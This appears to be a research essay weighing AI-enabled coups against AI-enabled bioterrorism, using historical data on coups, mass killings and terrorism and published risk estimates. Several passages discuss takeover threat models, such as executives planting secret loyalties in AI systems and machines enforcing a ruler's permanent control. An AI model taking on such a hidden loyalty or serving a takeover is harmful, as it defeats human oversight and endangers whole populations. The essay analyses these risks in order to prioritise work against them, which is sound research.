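If a successful power seizure and a successful mass killing do equal harm, the risk from power seizure is about 750 times as great as the risk from mass killing in the first world, while the risk from mass killing is about 30 times as great in the second. With the second world's leaders, the two risks are equal when about 3 million people hold the capability. That figure is within Righetti's 90% range for the number of capable people with AI, which runs from 206,000 to 4.9 million.

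## How much harm has followed from each kind of motive?

The calculations for restricted and widespread access assumed that a seizure of power and a mass killing do equal harm. Historically, neither has done a typical amount of harm. Most coups and most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody, but a few have been vastly worse.

### What follows a coup

Soldiers who overthrow a government often promise elections and sometimes hold them. Of the successful coups against dictatorships between 1950 and 1989, about one in eight led to democracy and 56% led to a new dictatorship. The rest only replaced the leader. Between 1990 and 2015, two in five led to democracy and half to a new dictatorship. Foreign donors probably explain part of the change, since after the Cold War they more often threatened to cut off aid unless a junta held elections.

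Niger's coup of February 2010 was among the mildest. President Mamadou Tandja had dissolved parliament and extended his term by three years. Soldiers stormed the palace and arrested him, and a handful of people died. A year later the junta held fair elections, which an opposition leader won. The restored democracy lasted until the coup of 2023.

Indonesia had one of the worst mass killings during a seizure of power. On the night of 30 September 1965, a group of officers kidnapped and killed six generals. General Suharto defeated them and blamed the Communist Party. Over the following months, the army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly party members and suspected sympathisers. Suharto meanwhile took over President Sukarno's powers, and he ruled until 1998.

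Niger is much closer to the usual case. There were 49 successful or failed coups in dictatorships from 1990 to 2014. The median change in the number of civilians killed by the government's side, from the year before the coup to the year after, was zero for failed coups, for coups that brought democracy and for coups that brought a new dictatorship. But deaths fell after only one of the 49 coups and rose after a number of others.

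### How often does a mass killing follow?

No published count seems to give the share of coups that led to mass killing, but a list of mass killings allows a rough estimate. *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino, 2016) examined all 32 campaigns since 1990 in which a state deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within its own borders. The latest began in 2013. Valentino looked for the event that set off each campaign, which was a rebel group's first major attack or a coup attempt in eight cases and a new leader taking power in six.

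Only one of those six new leaders came to power in a plain military coup, in Haiti in 1991. Four others came to power when rebels won, in Chad, in Congo-Brazzaville and twice in Afghanistan. In the sixth case, Rwanda in 1994, extremists took over the government after somebody shot down the president's plane. The coup lists exclude rebels, so they miss some of the seizures of power most closely linked to mass killing.

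Egypt's killings in 2013 also followed a coup, although Valentino gives protests as the trigger. Algeria is less clear. He dates its killings from 1991, before the army forced out the president in January 1992, but most of the deaths came afterwards. Roughly 40 coups succeeded worldwide between 1990 and 2013. About 5% of them led to a new mass killing within a year or so if only Haiti and Egypt count, or 10% if Algeria and Rwanda count too.

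For comparison, a new mass killing begins in just over 1% of countries each year, according to *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–2020*, a report by the Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The risk after a coup may therefore be five or ten times higher than usual. The coup doesn't cause all of that increase, because countries that have coups are already more dangerous than average.

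Two statistical comparisons link mass killings to recent changes of leader. Valentino found that 44% of his cases had a change of leader in the 12 months before the killing began, compared with 9% in the fifth year before. He studied only countries that went on to have a mass killing, so his figures can't show how often a new leader leads to one. Chesler and Verdeja (2025), in *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, looked at every country from 1989 to 2017 and separated successful coups from failed ones. Successful coups and serious battlefield defeats were the most consistent triggers, especially in unstable autocracies with little rule of law. The Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2025–26* now uses coup attempts from the past five years in its forecasts.

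The coups since 2020 may turn out worse than those of the 1990s. Coups succeeded in nine countries, and the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* describes ongoing mass killings in two of them, Myanmar and Sudan. Both countries also had massacres under earlier governments.

All these estimates depend on how long one waits after the seizure of power. Some of the worst killings came years later:

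| Seizure of power | Killing that followed | Years between | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, coup of 1913 | Armenians, from 1915 | 2 | 600,000 to 1.5 million |
| Germany, Hitler's removal of parliament's powers, 1933 | Europe's Jews, from 1941 | 8 | About 6 million |
| Indonesia, 1965–66 | Communists and suspected sympathisers | 0 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Burundi, coup of 1966 | Hutu, 1972 | 6 | 100,000 to 300,000 |
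| Uganda, coup of 1971 | Idi Amin's opponents and rival ethnic groups | 0 | 100,000 to 500,000 |
| Chile, coup of 1973 | Left-wing opponents | 0 | About 3,000 |
| Rwanda, coup of 1973 | Tutsi and moderate Hutu, 1994 | 21 | 500,000 to 800,000 |
| Ethiopia, coup of 1974 | Opponents of the junta, from 1976 | 2 | 30,000 to 500,000 |
| Argentina, coup of 1976 | Left-wing opponents | 0 | 9,000 to 30,000 |

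A count of killings within five years of a seizure of power would leave out the Holocaust and the mass killings in Burundi and Rwanda. With no time limit, any killings the country carried out decades later would be attributed to the coup. In Rwanda, for example, the killers of 1994 came from the ruling circle that the 1973 coup put in place, but a war and an assassination happened in between.

The seven post-1950 cases in the table account for roughly 1.2 to 3.1 million deaths. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a draft book that uses Powell and Thyne's data, counts 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024. That averages about 5,000 to 13,000 deaths per coup, although most coups led to almost none. The average is a poor predictor of deaths in the next coup, but it is the right figure for expected harm if the worst cases recur about as often as they used to.

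Self-coups are harder to assess, since nobody seems to have matched Goldsmith's list against the lists of mass killings. Yoon's attempt in South Korea killed nobody, while Hitler's self-coup led to more deaths than all the later coups in the table combined. Hitler became chancellor legally and then had parliament vote away its own powers while Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers were in the building.

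### Do rulers kill because they are afraid?

Governments kill most readily when someone threatens to remove them. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) studied popular uprisings with sweeping aims, such as bringing down the government, and found that just under half faced a mass killing of at least 1,000 civilians. Nonviolent uprisings were less likely to face one, even though they often succeeded, because they threatened leaders' lives less than violent ones did.

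*On Mass Killings Generally and Consolidative Mass Killings Specifically* (Karas, 2022) describes a similar process in Indonesia, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Burundi. In each country, a small military network had taken control of the state and of the few profitable exports. A mass political movement then tried to displace it. Neither side had much hope of wealth or safety without control of the state, and the rulers could neither buy off the movement nor make it obey. After the attempt to overthrow them failed, the rulers used mass killing to secure their hold on power.

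If rulers kill mainly because they fear being overthrown, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might kill fewer people. Obedient AI could give a ruler that security. This would support the hopeful view that secure power tends to improve people.

But some rulers killed most when they had little to fear. Stalin launched the Great Terror in 1937, twenty years after the revolution and long after he had beaten his main rivals. The murder of six million Jews did nothing to protect Hitler's rule, and it used up trains and labour during a war. Kim (2016) found that leaders who came to power through revolutions are more prone to mass killing, and that the turmoil just after a revolution doesn't fully explain this. He also found evidence that exclusionary ideologies, which deny some groups a place in society, help motivate mass killings. A ruler with such beliefs would be more dangerous once he was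 secure, because nobody could stop him.

### Deaths caused by governments

The best-known total for killing by governments comes from R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist who coined the word "democide" for such killing. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. He later raised the figure to 262 million for the whole century, mainly by adding China's famine of 1958–62 and deaths under colonial rule.

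Many specialists think Rummel's totals are much too high. He collected high and low published estimates for each country and settled on a figure in between, so errors in bad sources carried over into his totals. The method is also biased upwards, because estimates can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. If one source gives 100,000 deaths and another 2 million, the midpoint is over a million, even if the first source is far more careful.

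In 2004, Tomislav Dulić, a historian of the Balkans, checked Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and concluded that Rummel had greatly exaggerated them. Rummel replied that one country proved little about his world total. The Soviet figures matter more to that total. Rummel attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. Historians who have used the Soviet archives since they opened mostly estimate well under 20 million, including famine deaths.

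The famine under Mao killed tens of millions of people, though his government did not intend to starve them. It took grain from the villages to meet impossible targets, and officials prolonged the famine because they were afraid to report failure. These deaths count as harm from unchecked power, but they are poor evidence that rulers want people dead.

A more recent estimate is much lower. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 calculation by Charles Anderton that genocides and mass killings have killed more than 84 million civilians since 1900. Wars killed about 36 million combatants, and terrorism killed just under 250,000 people.

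On Anderton's figures, mass killing has taken about 340 times as many lives as terrorism. With Rummel's total the ratio is about 1,000, and if his total were ten times too high the ratio would still be about 100, so the dispute over his numbers doesn't change which has killed more people. But not all of the 84 million died because somebody seized power. Colonial governments and hereditary monarchs killed very large numbers of people without taking any power that their own laws denied them.

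The ratio is also weak evidence of what terrorists would do with better weapons. Rulers killed more people partly because they could command armies, keep lists of their citizens and run prisons, and no terrorist group without territory has had anything comparable.

### The largest terrorist attacks

Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and remain the deadliest terrorist attacks. In June 2014 Islamic State murdered between 1,100 and 1,700 captured cadets and soldiers from Camp Speicher in Iraq. Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Both Islamic State and Hamas governed territory at the time, so they had some of the advantages of a state. Before those two attacks, the second-deadliest was the August 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

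Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether 11 September was a freak event, as the large gap between its death toll and that of the second-deadliest attack might suggest. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. After removing 11 September, they fitted curves to the remaining attacks that had killed at least ten people and calculated how likely those curves made an attack of that size. They also resampled the data at random thousands of times to see how much the answer depended on which attacks were included.

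Deaths per attack follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are much more common than they would be for something like human height. Some attacks kill a thousand times as many people as the average one. Under the curve that Clauset and Woodard found plausible, called a power law, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again.

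On this curve, about one deadly attack in 37,000 kills at least 2,749 people, the death toll used for the September 11 attack in New York. Among 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is about 30%, or 35% after allowing for uncertainty about where the curve starts. Two other curves that fit the data about equally well give 19% and 11%, so the overall estimate is 11–35%. The September 11 attack was unusual, but the smaller attacks indicated that something like it could happen.

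Their estimate is less certain than that range suggests. When they looked only at international attacks, which make up 12% of the total, the chance came out at 48%. A part of the record can't be more likely to contain such an attack than the whole record, so at least one of the curves must be wrong.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as 11 September between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4–12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were about 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. No attack of that size happened. If there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, this is weak evidence against the forecast, since the estimated chance was at most 46%. The evidence is somewhat stronger if, as most databases suggest, there were well over 2,000 a year.

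The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published six replies. Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation noted in her *Editorial* (2013) that some discussants doubted whether attacks are independent draws from the same distribution. One war, for example, can produce hundreds of attacks. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

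### If the means change

Clauset and Woodard accept that their method assumes a stable world, and they name technology among the things likely to change. Extending the power law to attacks that kill a million people gives about one every 70,000 years, assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year. But there are no data on attacks that large. Nearly all the attacks used to fit the curve involved bombs, guns or fire, and a truck bomb cannot kill a million people. The death toll of a contagious disease would depend on how it spread and how well governments responded.

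Clauset and Woodard found that attacks with unconventional weapons are more likely to be extremely deadly than attacks with guns, knives or explosives, but are so rare that they contribute less to the overall risk of a very deadly attack. An AI that made them more common would raise that risk even if no attacker became more violent.

Past deaths caused by rulers could mislead in the same way. Some people ordered to kill refused, worked slowly or warned the victims, so the same orders might have killed more people if machines had carried them out. Better surveillance could also let a ruler control people without killing many of them, so the death toll could rise or fall as the tyranny got worse.

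### What states did with biological weapons

States have run far larger biological weapons programmes than any terrorist group. Japan's Unit 731 killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria during the 1930s and 1940s, and the Japanese army spread plague in Chinese towns. Estimates of deaths from those outbreaks range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union had stockpiled tonnes of smallpox. In 1979 an accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, over ten times as many as the anthrax letters of 2001 killed.

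The gap is similar for chemical weapons. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed up to 5,000 people in a day, about nine times the deaths START counted from 35 years of CBRN attacks by non-state actors.

This record shows that many governments were willing to prepare for mass death, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted it. For years, Soviet leaders held weapons that could have started a pandemic, and they never used them. The United States also had a large programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969. Governments mostly built such weapons because they feared their rivals had them. If they had used a contagious agent, it could have spread back to their own people.

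Japan and Iraq used their chemical or biological weapons against people who could not retaliate in kind. This suggests that fear of retaliation restrained other states with such weapons at least as much as conscience did. If so, a ruler with no rival strong enough to retaliate would have less reason to hold back, and a vaccine for his followers would reduce his fear of infecting his own side.

### Which side should killing by rulers count for?

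Rulers have carried out nearly all the largest deliberate killings. Butcher and colleagues count non-state groups such as Islamic State among the perpetrators, but no private group has killed on the scale of Hitler, Stalin or Mao.

The totals for the two risks depend heavily on which risk these deaths are counted under. Most of the 84 million would count as misuse in Martin's broad sense of the word, which includes totalitarian takeovers, but in the narrow sense the misuse total would be under 250,000.

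Such killing can reasonably be counted as harm from concentrated power. The killers first needed control of a state, and what might have stopped them, such as courts, elections and soldiers who refuse, are checks on power. Their aims were also usually political. Butcher and colleagues think that most perpetrators of targeted mass killing want to drive a group out, frighten it into submission or use it as a scapegoat, and that few want to destroy it completely.

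One objection is that some rulers did want a whole people dead, for reasons that had little to do with staying in office. Someone with that wish but no state would look like a mass-casualty actor, as Nakam did when it planned to poison six million Germans. The second premise of the argument for ranking power-seizure first is that very few people want mass death. This seems less true of rulers than of the public. The premise is more plausible if it refers to people who want everyone dead, since even the worst rulers meant to spare their own side.

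Other cases fit neither category. In 1763 Sir Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, urged a subordinate to spread smallpox among Native Americans with infected blankets and to try any other method that might "Extirpate this Execrable Race". Transformer reports that about a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, and that nobody knows how many of those deaths the plan caused. Amherst was an officer of an established government in wartime, so a count limited to usurpers and terrorists would miss people like him, even if they used AI.

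Deaths that could be counted under either motive should be counted under only one. If the Holocaust is used as evidence of how harmful a seizure of power can be, it can't also be used as evidence that a terrorist with a virus would want to kill millions.

### Permanent rule has no past frequency

Every case in these records has ended or could still end. Foreign armies removed the Nazis, the Khmer Rouge and Idi Amin. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors killed far fewer people. Suharto resigned in 1998 after riots, when his ministers and generals stopped supporting him. The Kim family's rule of North Korea since 1948 is probably the closest to lasting total control, but it depends on officials, soldiers and trade with China.

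No past ruler has controlled the whole world or governed without human helpers. A ruler who did both would face no foreign army and no mutiny, and his regime might outlast him if his machines kept following his instructions. History provides no base rate for permanent rule because it has never been possible. The fall of every earlier empire is therefore only weak evidence that such a regime would fall.

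Expected harm can depend almost entirely on that missing rate. Suppose that an ordinary seizure of power does one unit of harm and a permanent one does a million. If one seizure in 10,000 became permanent, permanent seizures would account for 99% of the expected harm. If one in 100 million did, they would account for 1%. The history of coups doesn't help us choose between those two rates. The same problem affects the worst case for mass-casualty terrorism, because nobody has ever released a disease that could kill everyone.

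## How do researchers rank the two risks, and how far do base rates carry their rankings?

The worst outcomes have no historical rate, so anyone who ranks the two risks has to rely partly on judgement. Few researchers have published a probability for either risk, and hardly any have published one for both.

### Davidson's 10%

Tom Davidson gave the best-known estimate of the risk of a seizure of power. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, published on 17 July 2025, he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at "10% or something" (transcript: The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*). He would expect around 2% if current political trends continued and AI played no part.

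The 2% is the part that can be checked against history. At the worldwide rate of 1.3 self-coups per 100 leader-years, a country would have a 32% chance of at least one attempt in 30 years. Davidson's figure works out at about 0.07% a year, roughly a twentieth of that rate, so he thinks the United States is much safer than the average country. His figure is also below 0.2% a year, the upper limit for ordinary coup attempts based on the record of rich, old democracies. He told AXRP that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but recently less so against leaders who remove the checks on their own power, and gave Hungary and Venezuela as examples.

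The other eight percentage points come from what he expects of AI. On AXRP in August 2025, he gave the same 10% and roughly explained it. He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that little will constrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that one of them would do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, or that the scheme would work if they did, and he suggested 40% for each. Multiplying these gives 16%, and if the other conditions together have a 60% chance, the total is about 10%.

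Davidson wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a company head and a head of state are separate routes to a coup. Two independent routes at 10% each would give 19%. He called his number "very made up". It also covers only the United States, and he thinks rulers of already fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, are more likely to succeed.

He takes the wish for more power almost for granted, so it hardly reduces his estimate. As evidence, he says that many current heads of state and chief executives of large technology companies are plainly power-seeking, and he accuses Elon Musk of altering the instructions of Grok, his company's AI model, to promote political views Musk likes. The 40% for doing something egregious is closer to what the historical records measure. It falls within the range for presidents at the end of their last term, between a quarter and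 a half of whom tried to stay. But most of those who tried did so by publicly proposing a constitutional amendment. Planting a secret loyalty in an army's machines is much more drastic, so the record of term limits doesn't support a figure as high as 40%.

### Why Davidson ranks coups above terrorism

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are probably the second most important danger from AI, after a takeover by AI itself and ahead of biological attacks by terrorists. He puts coups first when he also considers how many people already work on each problem. He said he hadn't thought in depth about the comparison with terrorism.

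He explained this with both halves of the argument from motives, saying that "there are very many people who want more power" and that few people want everyone to die. He cited no counts of coups or terrorist plots for either claim, but the records support both.

He also gave reasons that would apply even if the two motives were equally common:

- The people who want power will control the strongest AI by default, while terrorists would have to get access to it.
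- Nearly everyone with power wants to prevent a plague, so companies and governments have good reason to test for dangerous capabilities and build defences. The same people are the likely culprits in a coup.
- A new ruler could hold on to power for a very long time, whereas a biological weapon is unlikely to kill everyone.

These reasons could support his ranking without historical evidence. The rarity of omnicidal people matters most to his claim that keeping them away from dangerous systems is "not that hard". That claim would be much less true if millions of people could download such a system, as the calculations with a billion capable people showed.

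### 80,000 Hours and the 2026 summit

80,000 Hours rates extreme power concentration "Recommended - highest priority" but gives no probability. It rates its profile *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* "Recommended". The difference is weak evidence about which danger is larger, because the ratings also reflect how neglected and how solvable each problem is. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Many more people work on biosecurity. Hadshar also advises most readers to bear power concentration in mind but not to work on it directly yet, since badly planned efforts could backfire.

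Hadshar uses history mainly to show how few people a coup needs. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These cases don't show how many people want to attempt a coup, and she accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Some of the other routes to power she describes are legal. For example, a company could grow so rich that governments depended on its taxes more than on their citizens, and the historical rate of coups is no guide to how likely that is.

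People who work on the most extreme risks have also moved towards this view. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 they rated whether several problems should get more or less of the field's resources. For preventing people from using AI to take over, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more, the strongest agreement on any problem.

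In a separate poll linked to the summit, sixteen people ranked nine areas for a highly capable person to work in, assuming that person could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, AI that seeks power for itself came second, and biological risk came fifth. The poll's organiser warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents were probably unrepresentative.

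The median respondent to the larger survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, but neither survey asked for separate probabilities of a coup and a plague. Someone could think a plague is more likely than a coup and still send the next talented person to work on coups, because fewer people are working on them. One of the 59 respondents gave a similar reason, saying that national security agencies will probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism but are themselves a likely source of an authoritarian state.

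The choice of respondents matters too. A critic of the larger survey objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, and had given them essays promoting concern about human takeover shortly before surveying them. The person who ran the survey replied that attendees had voted for many of those essays, and many had probably answered before reading them. Even so, respondents who know one another and read the same essays do not provide 59 independent judgements. The survey is better evidence that opinion in this group has changed than that the change was justified.

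### The case for worrying more about mass killing

Some people who work on biological risk think the historical record is misleadingly reassuring. They argue that bioterrorism has been rare because the technology is difficult, and that many people would be willing to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. For disasters that kill a substantial fraction of humanity, leaving aside AI systems that act on their own, one rough breakdown on this view assigns about 80% of the risk to terrorists and other non-state attackers, 15% to states and 5% to accidents by well-meaning scientists. Most of the states' share comes from accidental or unauthorised releases.

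These are shares of an unknown total, and the person who proposed them warned against taking them too literally. Terrorists account for 0.8% if the total risk is 1%, and 8% if it is 10%. The breakdown therefore can't show whether bioterrorism is more likely than a seizure of power.

The argument's main assumption is that many people have a latent motive for mass killing, which the record of attacks can't confirm or rule out. The count of six groups since 1945 is far too low to support "many people", but an estimate based on the rate of mass shootings would be much higher.

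In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports interviews with biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who say biological weapons are difficult to make. Olvera thinks near-term AI may change this less than people expect. If the professionals are right, the rarity of attacks is weaker evidence that few people want to carry them out, but any difficulty that AI doesn't remove would also keep the risk low for now.

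### Extinction or a bad future

Researchers also disagree about how much it matters whether the harm is permanent, which has little to do with how often people attempt either kind of harm. Some longtermists, who judge actions mainly by their effects on the very long run, doubt that the recent shift in focus towards power concentration makes sense. Extinction would be permanent, while the effects of most human decisions fade within years or centuries. Dictatorships, for example, have often ended when the dictator died. On this view, a danger that could kill everyone should normally come before one that would leave most people alive. Engineered pandemics could kill everyone, though many longtermists think misaligned AI is more likely to cause extinction.

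People who defend the shift reply that AI could make a regime much more durable, since machines could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. They also question whether human extinction would end everything of value, because if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of technology might well evolve while the Earth was still habitable. One defender thinks there is a below 1% chance that something before 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, but a better than even chance that something before then will meaningfully change how good that life's future is. The second estimate covers every such event, not just seizures of power.

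Both sides could accept all the data on coups and terrorism and still disagree, because they differ about how long the effects would last and whether a later species could make up for human extinction. The doubters also suspect that the shift toward worrying about tyranny is partly social. Power struggles at AI companies and in American politics have made that danger more vivid, and more people outside the longtermist community are willing to oppose tyranny than to worry about extinction.

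### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The forecasts with the clearest methods are about epidemics. Righetti estimates that if AI help raised the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, expected deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year, a loss he values at roughly $100 billion. If AI could also help find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to about 50,000.

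Of these estimates, Righetti's depends most directly on motive, because his expected number of epidemics is proportional to the share of capable people who would try to cause one. Historical evidence enters his model mostly through that share, and about two past cases are barely enough to estimate it.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell back to about 0.4%. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that a model released in April 2025 already had.

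These experts estimated the overall risk, so their answers don't separate how many people would try from how many could succeed. No comparable survey about AI-enabled coups seems to exist.

Estimates of the worst case are lower. *Exaggerating the risks* reports that many leading effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%. The author thinks these estimates are somewhat too high.

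### Can the numbers be compared?

The estimates cover different events and periods. The last column below converts each to 30 years by assuming that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Source | Event | Original estimate | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Coup in the United States, without AI | 2% in 30 years | 2% |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 10% in 30 years | 10% |
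| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, with AI help and no safeguards | 1.0% a year | 26% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.6% a year | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Epidemic caused by people, killing over 100,000, with AI as good as top virologists | 1.5% a year | 36% |
| Leading effective altruists | Existential catastrophe from biological causes | 1.0–3.3% by 2100 | 0.4–1.2% |

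The epidemics look more likely than the coup, but neither risk is likely to stay constant from year to year. Davidson expects the danger of a coup to rise and then pass, perhaps within a single four-year term, depending on whether the AI systems that governments adopt obey one person or the law. The risk of an epidemic could fall as vaccines and screening improve. The estimates of epidemic risk with AI are also conditional on AI reaching a certain level, while Davidson's 10% includes the chance that it doesn't.

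The harms also differ. Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year add up to 420,000 over 30 years. A 10% risk of a coup would be equally bad only if the coup did as much harm as 4.2 million deaths. Coups since 1950 have led to about 5,000 to 13,000 deaths each on average, less than 1/300 of that number. Davidson's ranking therefore depends on the expectation that an AI-enabled coup in the United States would be far worse than past coups, either because it destroyed an established democracy or because it lasted. He could well be right, but this expectation can't be confirmed from the record of past coups.

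Comparing only the worst outcomes gives a different result. Suppose one AI-enabled coup in ten led to permanent control over most of the world. The chance of that happening within 30 years would be 1%, which is within the range for an existential biological catastrophe. Biology would be the larger risk if the share were one in a hundred, and the coup would be if it were one in two.

### What would change each ranking?

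Davidson says the danger from terrorists depends on how far openly available models lag behind the best private ones, and on how quickly defences improve. He would have reason to rank terrorism higher if anyone could download a model with dangerous biological skills before vaccines and screening were ready. Such wide access would also make a coup less likely, because a usurper would no longer have exclusive access to powerful AI. His ranking could reverse even if he kept the same view of what people want.

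80,000 Hours would have less reason to rank power concentration so highly if AI progress were gradual and several companies stayed close together. Both 80,000 Hours and the people surveyed at the summit might also lower their ratings if many more people began to work on the problem. Amodei also fears the seizure of power more than destruction. He reasons mostly from what each kind of actor could do, so a count of coups would probably not change his mind.

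Those who put extinction first would need good evidence, which past dictatorships can't provide, that a regime run by machines could last indefinitely.

The most useful evidence on whether many would-be mass murderers lack only the means would be what happens once the means are available. If a million people could make a dangerous virus, and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be about ten attempts in a decade. A decade without any would almost rule out that rate, and would be strong evidence against the most pessimistic views of human motives. But it would hardly change Righetti's estimate that about one capable person in 20 million tries each year, because at that rate there would be a 61% chance of no attempts in ten years.
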